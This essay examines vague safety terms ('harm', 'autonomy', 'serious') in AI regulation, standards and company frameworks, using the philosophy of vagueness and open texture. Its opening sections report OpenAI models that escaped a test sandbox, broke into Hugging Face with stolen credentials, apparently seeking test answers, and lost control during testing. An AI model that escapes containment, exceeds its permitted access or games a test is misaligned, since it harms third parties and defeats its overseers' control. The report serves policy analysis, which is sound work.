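# Vague safety terms in standards and regulation: harm, autonomy and serious risk

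## The safety terms at issue and the decisions that depend on them

A regulator who supervises an AI system, or an engineer who assesses one, may have to decide whether it is true that "the system does not act autonomously in ways that create a serious risk of harm." Laws, technical standards and company policies on AI contain many such sentences, which depend on ordinary words like "autonomously", "serious" and "harm". These words are easy to apply in clear cases. An explosion that kills ten workers is a harm, and a misspelt street name on a map usually is not. In less clear cases, two careful readers can accept the same account of what happened and still disagree about whether the word applies.

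### Disputes over agreed facts

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and entered Hugging Face's systems with the help of stolen credentials, apparently looking for the answers to the test.

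Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told KQED that the hack "actually harmed a third party". California's emergency office had to answer a narrower question, whether the hack was a "critical safety incident" that AI developers must report under SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026. According to KQED, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of the sort OpenAI was running. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told state legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. The two statements are compatible because Calvin used "harmed" in its everyday sense, while Snow applied a statutory definition that leaves out much of what the everyday word covers. An assessor of the example sentence would have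 to settle which sense of "harm" it uses before looking at any evidence.

The same incident led to a dispute about severity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities at two levels, High and Critical. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" across many well-defended systems, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading the models had reached Critical. He conceded that the first route was open to argument, because it might also require an exploit of the most serious class, such as one that gives an attacker control over the core of an operating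 system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions on this point.

"Autonomy" had already caused a dispute in February over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing it without the extra safeguards that the Preparedness Framework provides for, which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it poses a high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but Calvin answered that it did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model's lack of autonomy.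 But even if the two sides had agreed on everything the model could do, they would still have disagreed about "in conjunction with".

### Predicates, extensions and borderline cases

In logic, a predicate is an expression that forms a complete statement when combined with a subject, as "is harmful" does in "this product is harmful". A safety predicate is a word or phrase that a safety rule or claim applies to a system, an event or a risk. A predicate's extension is the set of cases to which it applies. The extension of "prime number" includes 7 but not 8, and every whole number is either in it or not.

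The term "has long-range autonomy" clearly applies to a model that works unaided for several days, but not to a tool that completes one line of code and then stops. A model that works for four hours and then has to ask an engineer for a password is a borderline case, which is a case where a term neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, even when all the facts are known. Somebody who has read the whole log of the model's work may still find no right answer about whether it has long-range autonomy.

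With these notions the example sentence can be written more exactly. Let *A* be the set of the system's actions that it performs autonomously, and *R* the set of its actions that create a serious risk of harm. The sentence then amounts to the claim that *A* and *R* have no member in common:

*A* ∩ *R* = ∅

The claim is false if any action clearly belongs to both sets. An action that is borderline for *A* doesn't affect the claim if it is clearly outside *R*, so nobody needs to decide whether a spelling checker acts autonomously when it moves a comma. The claim stays open if no action is clearly in both sets but some action is borderline for both, or borderline for one and clearly in the other. *R* also depends on what "harm" and "serious" mean. It grows if "harm" includes lost data as well as wounds, and it grows again if a one-in-a-million chance of death is enough to make a risk "serious".

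A definition can move the boundary of a vague term, but it usually relies on other terms that are vague themselves. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" partly by numerical thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The number 50 is exact, but "serious injury" is not, and the definition also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". The Act defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but sets no minimum level. A case may also arise that the drafters of a definition never imagined, a possibility that philosophers call open texture.

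### How a term passes from one document to another

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Polish legal site Infor.pl, in *Nie każdy błąd AI można naprawić*, lists the outcomes that make an incident serious: a death or serious damage to a person's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The AI system may lead to these outcomes directly or indirectly. Because the definition itself uses the word "serious" three times, whoever applies the Act still has to decide what counts as serious for an injury, a power cut or a polluted river.

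Official guidance sets out how a public authority reads the law. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments and examples from companies and others. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) observed that the AI Act leaves many terms in its definition of a serious incident undefined or vague, and that clarifying them is one of the guidance's three goals. Guidance normally has less force than the law it explains. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* describes the Commission's guidance on another law, which covers the security of digital products. That guidance explains the law in more than 80 pages, with examples and flowcharts. It is not binding, but the authorities that enforce the law will probably look to it for a consistent reading, so a company that departs from it takes a risk.

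Bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the European organisations CEN and CENELEC publish technical standards, which contain requirements or definitions and often a test method. The EU's standards for AI are incomplete. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, an amending law of July 2026 postponed the obligations on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, so that the necessary standards and support measures could be put in place.

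A company safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangers it tests for, how it grades them and what it will do at each grade. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and follow it. The California Legislature also wanted each developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the state trusts companies to design their own practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. One effect is that the wording of a company's policy can become legally binding. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness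 Framework as a voluntary document, but SB 53 turned a dispute about its wording into a possible violation of the law.

Someone also has to interpret the company's duties. In Europe, a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI models covers, among other things, who inside a company is responsible for which risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that part of the code using the usual legal methods: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. These methods can give different results. For example, the ordinary meaning of "injury" might exclude a panic attack that the purpose of a rule would include.

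The last document is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Suppose a statute forbids systems that create a risk of serious injury, and guidance defines a serious injury as one that leads to a hospital stay. A technical standard then requires engineers to run the system through 10,000 simulated situations and count those in which a person would need hospital treatment. In the safety case, they report two such situations, fewer than the permitted maximum of five, and conclude that the system complies. Each step replaces the term with something easier to check. If some grave injuries never lead to a hospital stay, the guidance is too narrow, and a system that the statute forbids can pass the test.

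### What follows from a classification

These terms matter in practice in large part because they trigger duties. Under SB 53, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025). The table lists what a company must do, or has promised to do, when one of five terms applies.

| Term | Where it appears | What follows if it applies | Reported by |
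|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident | SB 53 (California) | Report to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the developer believes there is an imminent threat of death or injury | CalMatters |
| Serious incident | AI Act (EU) | Report within 15 days as a rule, 10 days after a death, 2 days for especially serious incidents or widespread infringements | Infor.pl |
| Severe incident | Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report within a month after that | Mondaq |
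| High (cybersecurity) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Tighter security and safeguards against misuse and misalignment | Nolan |
| Critical (cybersecurity) | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Nolan |

Bans and pauses depend on similar judgements. The EU's amending law of July 2026 prohibits AI systems made to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mondaq, it also prohibits placing a system on the market without "reasonable safety measures" against such use, so the legality of an ordinary image generator can depend on how "reasonable" is interpreted. In August, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra, then an upcoming model, over the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

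An event that one term does not cover may fall under another. The Hugging Face hack did not trigger a duty to report under SB 53, but a coalition of state attorneys general saw in OpenAI's conduct an "imminent risk of substantial harm" to their states, in the words of the Iowa Attorney General. California sued OpenAI in November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's allegation of a "public nuisance creating risk to public safety", a charge that rests on older law and does not require a critical safety incident. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that, according to the state, OpenAI admitted having lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had made public. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.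 The figure of 80 should be read with some care, because it depends on what the person counting accepts as a loss of control.

In Europe, OpenAI filed a serious incident report about the hack. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a commentary on a training firm's website, doubted that the AI Act required one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, took the incident to be reportable but warned that future ones may not be. OpenAI has also called for a change to the Californian law. It wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for "potential serious incidents". According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI proposes to define these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would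 cover events like the Hugging Face hack even if nobody was injured.

### Missing facts and unclear meanings

Some disagreements about whether a safety term applies come from ignorance of the facts. When KQED described the Hugging Face hack, it was still unclear whether the models had taken data belonging to customers or partners. Investigators can find out by examining server logs. OpenAI faced a similar gap with GPT-5.3-Codex. It wrote in the model's safety report that it had no definitive evidence of High capability in cybersecurity, but it chose to treat the model as High anyway.

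Suppose an engineer at Hugging Face worked through two nights to contain the attack and had migraines for a week afterwards. Her doctor could record the length and strength of every migraine and establish beyond doubt that exhaustion caused them. No further medical test would settle whether the incident caused a "bodily injury", because that depends on whether the term covers migraines like hers. A court, legislature or regulator can settle it by deciding how to use the term.

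Lawyers have developed good tools for the first kind of problem. Under the AI Act, as Infor.pl explains, a provider must report an incident once a causal link with its system is reasonably likely. Under the guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the reporting period starts when a manufacturer has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a severe incident has occurred. Both rules set how much evidence is enough, but neither helps a company that knows exactly what happened decide whether it was severe.

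The two problems often occur together, which makes it hard to know what to ask for. OpenAI told Nolan that it has no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and relies on its own experts' judgement and on proxies, which are tests of something measurable that stands in for the ability itself. Better tests could show how many hours GPT-5.3-Codex works without help, but someone would still have to decide how many hours make a period "extended". To challenge OpenAI's conclusion, a critic needs to know whether the company was unsure how long the model could work or had never chosen a threshold.

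## Vagueness, open texture, ambiguity and disputes about values

With a fixed number of hours, OpenAI's critics would have known what to measure in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the dispute over "in conjunction with" would have remained. Fixing one kind of unclarity can leave another in place, so a drafter needs to know which kind a term has. The kinds that matter most for safety terms are vagueness, open texture, ambiguity and disputes about values, and "harm" illustrates all four.

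### Four kinds of unclarity in "harm"

A term is vague if it has borderline cases in ordinary use, with no sharp point at which it stops applying. "Harm" clearly applies to a broken leg and not to a moment's irritation, but an evening of moderate anxiety after a chatbot's cruel answer is a borderline case. Measuring the anxiety exactly would not settle whether it is a harm.

A term is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. If a chatbot falsely states that a teacher has a conviction for theft, she suffers harm in the sense of damage to her reputation but not in the sense of bodily injury, and neither answer is borderline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness by what a speaker can do about each. "Child" can mean a son or daughter of any age, or a young person, and a speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which she meant.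 She can't make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, and listeners would take her to be using it in a special way for a special purpose. Similarly, a drafter who writes "bodily harm" resolves the ambiguity but leaves it unclear whether a bruise counts.

Ambiguity is also easy to confuse with generality. In a statute, "harm" may cover injuries, financial losses and damaged reputations, just as "child" covers both boys and girls. A general term can still be clear. For example, "prime number" covers infinitely many numbers but has no borderline cases.

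Open texture is the possibility that an unforeseen case will arise that a term's existing meaning does not settle, however carefully the term was defined. Suppose a law treats physical harm and loss of data as separate matters, and surgeons later begin to fit patients with implants that store memories. A faulty update then deletes a year of one patient's memories from her implant. She has lost part of her mind through the loss of a file, so the event has all the features of both an injury and a data loss, a combination the drafters never had to consider. The bruise, by contrast, is a doubtful case of harm only because it is so minor.

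A contested concept is a term whose proper meaning people dispute because they hold different values. Suppose a young man talks about religion with a chatbot for several months and then leaves his church. His parents think the chatbot harmed him, and he thinks it did him good. They could all have read every line of the conversations and still disagree, because they have different views about what makes a life go well.

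An assessor can also call a case borderline too early. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, detectives once could not close some murder cases because the suspect had an identical twin, until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. Those cases were borderline only relative to the methods of the time. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible method of inquiry could settle, and only absolute borderline cases show that a term is vague. People tend to stop investigating once they accept that a case is borderline, and accepting it also limits what they may claim. A shipowner who concedes that her ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy" concedes that she does not know it is seaworthy. The same holds for an engineer who concedes that a system is a borderline case of "safe".

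### The sorites argument

Vague terms cause trouble for logic as well as for assessors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the standard puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the 4th century BC, who is usually credited with asking how many grains make a heap (*soros* in Greek). For a safety example, suppose a hospital uses an AI system to decide the order in which its emergency department sees patients, and the system ranks a woman with a heart attack too low. Every minute without treatment destroys a little more of her heart muscle. Let *S*(*n*) mean "a delay of *n* minutes is a serious harm to her", and let ¬ stand for "not". The argument runs as follows.

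1. A delay of one minute is not a serious harm: ¬*S*(1).
2. For every number *n*, if a delay of *n* minutes is not a serious harm, neither is a delay of *n* + 1 minutes: ¬*S*(*n*) → ¬*S*(*n* + 1).
3. From 1 and 2, a delay of two minutes is not a serious harm: ¬*S*(2).
4. From 3 and 2, a delay of three minutes is not a serious harm: ¬*S*(3). The same step works again for four minutes, five minutes and so on.
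5. After 599 such steps, a delay of ten hours is not a serious harm: ¬*S*(600).

The conclusion is absurd, although each step looks plausible. The second premise is attractive because no cardiologist could identify a difference that one minute makes. A vague term that applies to one case seems to apply to any case that differs only slightly, a feature philosophers call tolerance. The argument also works in the other direction. If a ten-hour delay is a serious harm, so is a delay of 599 minutes, and repeating this step eventually makes a one-minute delay a serious harm that the hospital has to report. A company could use the first version to argue that a duty doesn't apply to it, and an overeager regulator could use the second to extend the duty to trivial cases.

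The logician George Boolos pointed out that the second premise is in worse shape than it looks. When its steps are chained together, it implies that if a delay of one minute is not serious, then a delay of 600 minutes is not serious either, which nobody believes. So the premise ought to go. But if it is false, then by ordinary logic there is some number *n* for which

¬*S*(*n*) and *S*(*n* + 1)

and a single minute turns an acceptable delay into a serious harm. Most people find this about as hard to accept as the original conclusion.

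### Whether a threshold is discovered or chosen

In *Vagueness*, Mahtani (2018) lists the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth among the most popular answers to the puzzle. These theories differ on what a regulator does when she writes a number into a rule.

Epistemicists think that the sharp boundary exists but nobody can find it. On this view, some particular minute, perhaps the 47th, turns the delay into a serious harm, so the second premise is false and the argument fails. Timothy Williamson, a leading defender of the view, holds that speakers' dispositions to use a word fix its boundary. But nobody can survey all those dispositions, and nobody knows the function that leads from them to the boundary. The function seems to be unknowable, because the only way to recognise it would be to check its results against boundaries that nobody can know. Knowledge also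 needs a margin for error. A doctor can know that a delay is serious only if slightly shorter delays are serious too, so a correct verdict right at the boundary is luck. On this view, a regulator who chooses 60 minutes may be wrong about the meaning of "serious" and have no way to learn by how much. The theory keeps classical logic, in which every statement is either true or false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even its proponents grant that it is intuitively implausible.

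Supervaluationists, such as Kit Fine (1975), deny that a vague term has a hidden boundary. They hold that ordinary use leaves the boundary undecided, so the term has many sharpenings, which are precise readings that respect all its clear cases. Suppose that any cut-off from 20 to 180 minutes is a sharpening of "serious harm" for the woman in the example. "A delay of 200 minutes is a serious harm" is then true because it is true on every sharpening, and the same statement about ten minutes is false because it is false on every sharpening. For 90 minutes the sharpenings disagree, and the statement is neither true nor false. The second premise of the sorites is false because every sharpening has some minute at which the harm becomes serious, though the minute differs between sharpenings. On this view, a regulator who sets a threshold is stipulating it, and can pick any number from 20 to 180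 without contradicting the meaning of the term. A threshold of 500 would contradict it by excluding clear cases such as 200 minutes. Oddly, the view makes it true that some minute marks the boundary, but not true of any particular minute that it does.

Degree theorists hold that a statement can be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that "a delay of *n* minutes is not a serious harm" is completely true when *n* is 0 and loses 1/240 of its truth every minute, until it is completely false at four hours. In one well-known version of the theory, "if A, then B" falls short of full truth by exactly as much as B is less true than A. Each step of the sorites is then true to degree 1 − 1/240, or about 0.996, which explains why people accept it. The small losses add up over 240 steps, so the conclusion is completely false. On this view, seriousness is a matter of degree, and a threshold marks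 the degree that somebody considers high enough for a duty. A fine that grows with the delay would fit the theory better than one that starts at 60 minutes. A common objection is that the theory replaces one sharp boundary with hundreds of exact numbers, and nobody can say why the right degree for some delay is 0.62 rather than 0.63.

A smooth curve for a vague term can show probabilities rather than degrees of truth. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* draws one for "tall" by letting the threshold vary around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and calculating the probability that a man's height exceeds it. A man of 185 cm is above the threshold about 84 per cent of the time. Such a curve would also suit a group of assessors who each apply their own sharp cut-off.

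None of the three theories gives a regulator a way to find the right number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests judging a more precise definition by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much ordinary usage it preserves. It adds that the best balance sometimes means excluding cases the word used to cover. The hospital's figure of 60 minutes is simple and may not change how any clear case is classified. Whether it is fruitful depends on medicine and on what the hospital can do with the reports.

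A third category for unclear cases would only postpone the problem. If delays below 20 minutes are acceptable, delays above 180 are serious and those in between go to a committee, someone still has to explain why a delay of 20 minutes goes to the committee and a delay of 19 doesn't. "Borderline case" has borderline cases too, a phenomenon known as higher-order vagueness, although several philosophers regard it as an illusion. The committee may still be a good idea, but the rule has to stipulate which cases go to it.

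### Cases that nobody foresaw

All of this assumes that the cases lie along a known scale, such as minutes of delay. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann was interested in cases that don't. In *Verifiability* (1945) he argued that observation cannot conclusively verify a statement about the world. In his first example, which Shapiro and Roberts quote at length in *Open Texture and Analyticity* (2019), someone claims that there is a cat next door. Waismann goes to look, sees the animal, strokes it and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The rules for using "cat" don't settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody made them for such an animal.

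Waismann also used the example of gold, a term that seems much better defined. Chemists of his time could identify gold by the characteristic lines in its spectrum. He imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes all the chemical tests for it, but gives off a new kind of radiation. He admitted that such things do not happen, but for his purpose it was enough that they might. People define gold in contrast to certain other metals and alloys, stop when the definition meets their needs, and overlook the other ways in which they have left it undefined.

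He then distinguished vagueness from open texture: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Shapiro and Roberts explain that people who find "tall" too vague can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres, because they know in advance that the doubtful cases will concern height. With open texture, they don't know what the doubt will be about, so they can't write a rule to settle it.

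Shapiro and Roberts also define open texture formally. A predicate *P* has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that nothing in the established use of *P*, and nothing in the non-linguistic facts, determines whether *P* holds of *a*. The object does not have to exist, so "gold" may have open texture even if we can classify every piece of metal ever found as gold or not gold. The definition includes many ordinary borderline cases, and Shapiro and Roberts decline to decide whether open texture is a kind of vagueness or vagueness a kind of open texture. Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness, but *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* rejects that description as unjust to the idea. However open texture is classified, a drafter can list only the doubtful cases she already knows about.

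In some of these examples, the trouble starts when an assumption behind the normal use of a word fails. Shapiro and Roberts borrow the example of "mother" from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Adoption and stepmothers aside, people could long assume that the same woman produced the egg, carried the foetus and brought up the child. Reproductive medicine separated these roles, and it became pointless to ask which woman was the real mother. The memory implant raises a similar problem, because a rule that separates injuries from data losses assumes that nobody keeps their memories in a file. Drafters can't foresee every case, but they can write down some of the assumptions behind their terms and watch for technology that breaks them.

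Speakers can fairly easily repair a term once an unforeseen case has arisen. They can decide the case either way, let the word take on two meanings, or coin new terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother". Legislators could do the same for implants by creating an offence of "memory loss", though that term would also have open texture.

Science will probably be of little help in settling what counts as "harm" or "serious", because these words do not look like names for a division that a laboratory could find. It may help more with words for natural kinds, such as "gold" or "water", which many philosophers believe refer to whatever real division in nature scientists find. Chemists now define gold by its atomic number, so on this view Waismann's strange metal either is gold or is not, and a laboratory test could settle which. Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the theory,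 but they point out that even scientists classify for a purpose, so a botanist groups tomatoes with oranges while a cook groups them with lettuce.

A definition that covers every conceivable case may be the wrong aim. Shapiro and Roberts distinguish precise terms, whose extension is settled in every conceivable situation, from clear terms, which are defined well enough for the situations in which people actually use them. Few or no terms outside mathematics are precise, yet people still communicate successfully. A rule about triage systems can be clear without settling how it applies to resurrected patients. Some drafters leave terms vague on purpose, so how clear to make a rule is a separate question.

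### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers know open texture mainly through H. L. A. Hart. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, a lecture later published as an article, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word has a core of settled cases and a penumbra of debatable ones, in which the word neither obviously applies nor is obviously ruled out.

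Hart later described how an official might deal with cases in the penumbra. According to Bix's reconstruction in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* (1991), the official starts from the example the rule-makers had in mind, ordinary motor traffic, and asks whether the new case resembles it closely enough in relevant respects. Roller skates make some noise and endanger other visitors a little, but they are small and give off no exhaust. There are reasons on both sides, so the official has to choose. Over time, agreement may grow about the common cases and some of them move into the core, but new inventions keep adding cases to the penumbra.

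Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, attacked Hart's idea of a core of settled meaning. He imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but whether the rule forbids the memorial is much less obvious, and nobody can decide without asking what the rule is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, takes Fuller's larger point to be that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. On this reading, Fuller assumed that Hart's core rested on the ordinary meaning of single words, and the truck was a counterexample to that view.

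Fuller's problem arose in *Yates v. United States* (2015), which Schauer recounts in *Friedrich Waismann and the Distinctive Logic of Legal Language*. The US Supreme Court had to decide whether a fish was a "tangible object" under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law aimed at banking and financial misconduct. A fish is obviously a tangible object in ordinary English, but the Court held that it was not one for the purposes of the Act.

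The same thing can happen with a safety term. A surgical robot that opens a patient's abdomen plainly causes a wound, but a duty to report every wound a robot inflicts would overwhelm the regulator with reports of successful operations. The Hugging Face hack raises the same problem with an exclusion instead of a duty, because SB 53 excludes safety evaluations. If the exclusion exists to let developers provoke dangerous behaviour in a closed environment, it is doubtful whether its purpose extends to a test that breaks into another company. Defining "evaluation" more precisely would not remove that doubt. Fuller's cases therefore show a separate difficulty, a conflict between a rule's wording and its purpose, which can arise even when the word clearly applies. Later experiments have tested how people weigh the two.

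Hart took the phrase "open texture" from Waismann, but Bix argues that he meant something else by it. Waismann's cases were beyond anything speakers had been able to imagine, whereas Hart's legislators were thinking about cars and could easily have thought of roller skates. Waismann was also making a claim about language in general, while Hart wanted to explain why judges should have some discretion in applying rules. According to Bix, Hart sometimes conceded that judges could interpret rules in a way that left them no such discretion. Hart's objection was that judges could not then adapt the rules to changed circumstances. This is an argument about good policy, and it doesn't follow from the nature of words.

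An agency that wants discretion over the term "serious incident" has to show that discretion leads to better decisions than a fixed reading would. Pointing out that language is always open-textured is not enough, and a company may reply that it needs to know its duties in advance. Bix compares rules with conversation. If someone points at a skateboard and calls it "that vehicle", her friend finds the phrase quaint but understands her. The exact scope of a word matters much more in a rule, which has to guide many people in situations nobody has yet seen.

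Still, the two sorts of open texture may differ only in degree. Bix imagines a drafter who spends many hours listing everything in a park that might count as a vehicle and writes a detailed clause for each. The cases the drafter still fails to foresee will be stranger than roller skates and will begin to resemble Waismann's. Careful drafting can deal with much of what Hart described, though with diminishing returns.

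An official also has to answer when the language doesn't settle the question. Waismann's visitor can leave open whether the gigantic creature is a cat, but a court has to rule on the case before it. According to Schauer, the court then decides what the relevant words will mean rather than reporting what they already meant.

### Disputes about values

People can argue calmly about whether roller skates are vehicles, because they may care little about what "vehicle" means. Disputes over "fair" or "harmful" often involve deeper disagreements. The British philosopher W. B. Gallie described the extreme form in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), with art and democracy among his examples. People use such a concept to credit something with a valued achievement that has several parts, and rival groups give those parts different weights. One side may value democracy chiefly because citizens can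 remove a government, another because they take part in decisions. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word and defends that use with real arguments.

Gallie had terms of praise in mind, so "safe" fits his account better than "harm" does. Jeremy Waldron's *Vagueness in Law and Language* (1994) defines contestability more broadly and distinguishes it from vagueness and ambiguity. Under this definition, a term is contestable if more than one explanation of its meaning is plausible, it carries evaluative force, and people have therefore used it to express rival standards. "Harm" meets all three conditions.

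The clear cases usually show whether a dispute is about values. Two doctors who draw the line for a serious delay at 50 and 70 minutes still agree that one minute is not serious and ten hours is. The parents of the young man who left his church think his leaving was obviously a harm, while he thinks it was obviously a benefit. A compromise number would be meaningless to them. A regulator can still issue a rule about religious persuasion by chatbots, and the family can obey it, but the parents and their son will go on disagreeing about harm.

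Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, claim that different schools of AI policy rest on different theories of vagueness. They connect epistemicism with the attempt to learn human preferences from behaviour. A designer who believes that every question of value has a correct answer, and that we lack only the information to find it, will want to collect more data. They object that this method works badly where people's behaviour is hard to observe, or where observing it would mean surveillance or manipulation.

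Dobbe and colleagues link a second school to ontic incomparabilism, the view that the world itself provides no objective basis for preferring one definition of a concept to another. Its followers in AI policy stress that human values are many and have no common measure, and they typically respond with refusal, as when critics reject facial recognition altogether. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can lead to a more just society. Their remaining category is semantic indeterminism, the view that a concept is only as definite as the agreement among the people who use it. They see this view in research on algorithmic fairness, which has produced many competing definitions and tools for reducing bias, leaving the difficult choice to whoever selects the definition.

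The comparison is suggestive but loose. A person can believe in a hidden boundary for "heap" and also believe that liberty and safety have no common measure. Semantic indeterminism, as Dobbe and colleagues describe it, is also closer to a theory of linguistic communities than to Fine's theory of sharpenings. Most importantly, they use "vagueness" for any lack of unifying categories that would establish whether a system is safe, so the word covers both borderline cases and conflicts of value. Their practical proposal doesn't depend on this. They want developers to consult the people a system affects at every stage from specification to use, and to treat dissent as information about a faulty specification. They borrow the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, the options matter about equally and differ in kind, and neither is better than the other. Choosing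 between a triage system that saves the most lives and one that gives every district the same waiting time might be a hard choice. Consultation is a reasonable way to make that decision, but it would be a poor way to choose between 50 and 70 minutes if the parties care only that everyone uses the same number.

The table matches each kind of unclarity with its signs and remedies, including the conflict between wording and purpose that Fuller described.

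| Kind of unclarity | How to recognise it | What can remedy it | What cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The term clearly applies in one meaning and clearly fails to apply in another | Stating which meaning the text uses | A numerical threshold, or more facts about the case |
| Vagueness | The cases form a series of small steps, and informed readers agree about both ends but hesitate in the middle | A stipulated sharpening, such as a number of minutes | More facts about the case, or a third category without stipulated edges |
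| Open texture | A new kind of case breaks an assumption behind the normal use of the term | A decision or a new term, once the case is known | A more exact definition written in advance, which closes only the gaps its author can foresee |
| Contested concept | The parties accept the same facts and disagree even about cases that each finds clear | For the rule, a decision by a body whose authority the parties accept | For the dispute itself, a dictionary, a measurement or a compromise number |
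| Conflict between wording and purpose | The word clearly applies, but applying the rule would defeat its point | An exception, a stated purpose or a court's interpretation | A sharper boundary for the word |

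## Whether a safety text should be precise

A drafter can make a vague safety term precise by setting a number, but she may have good reasons not to. Suppose a city wants delivery robots to travel safely on its pavements. It can forbid them to exceed 6 kilometres an hour, or it can require them to travel at a speed that is reasonable in the circumstances. The speed limit is a bright-line rule, a legal norm for which lawmakers decide what is required before anyone acts. The requirement of reasonable speed is an open-ended norm, for which a court or an official decides this later, perhaps after a robot has injured someone. Legal theorists call open-ended norms "standards", but these are different from the technical standards of ISO or CEN-CENELEC.

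### Paying for precision early or late

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between a precise rule and a vague standard largely as a question of when someone gathers the information needed to apply the law. If a city sets a speed limit for robots, it has to find out once, in advance, how dangerous they are at various speeds. If the law only requires a "reasonable" speed, operators have to find this out when they program their robots, and judges have to do it again when they decide cases.

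The number of cases therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a health regulator wants hospitals to report every serious delay that an AI triage system causes. It could replace "serious" with a table of maximum delays for different illnesses. The research and consultation for the table would cost £2 million, and each case would then cost £1,000 to classify. Leaving "serious" undefined would cost only £200,000 in drafting, but each case would take up £10,000 of lawyers' and doctors' time. For *n* cases, the total costs are:

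Bright-line rule: £2,000,000 + £1,000 × *n*

Open-ended norm: £200,000 + £10,000 × *n*

The two costs are equal when *n* is 1,800,000 ÷ 9,000, or 200. With 50 cases, the table costs £2.05 million and the undefined word £0.7 million. With 1,000 cases, the table costs £3 million and the undefined word £10.2 million. Many of these cases never reach a court. For example, a hospital manager who asks a lawyer whether to report a delay is also paying for an interpretation.

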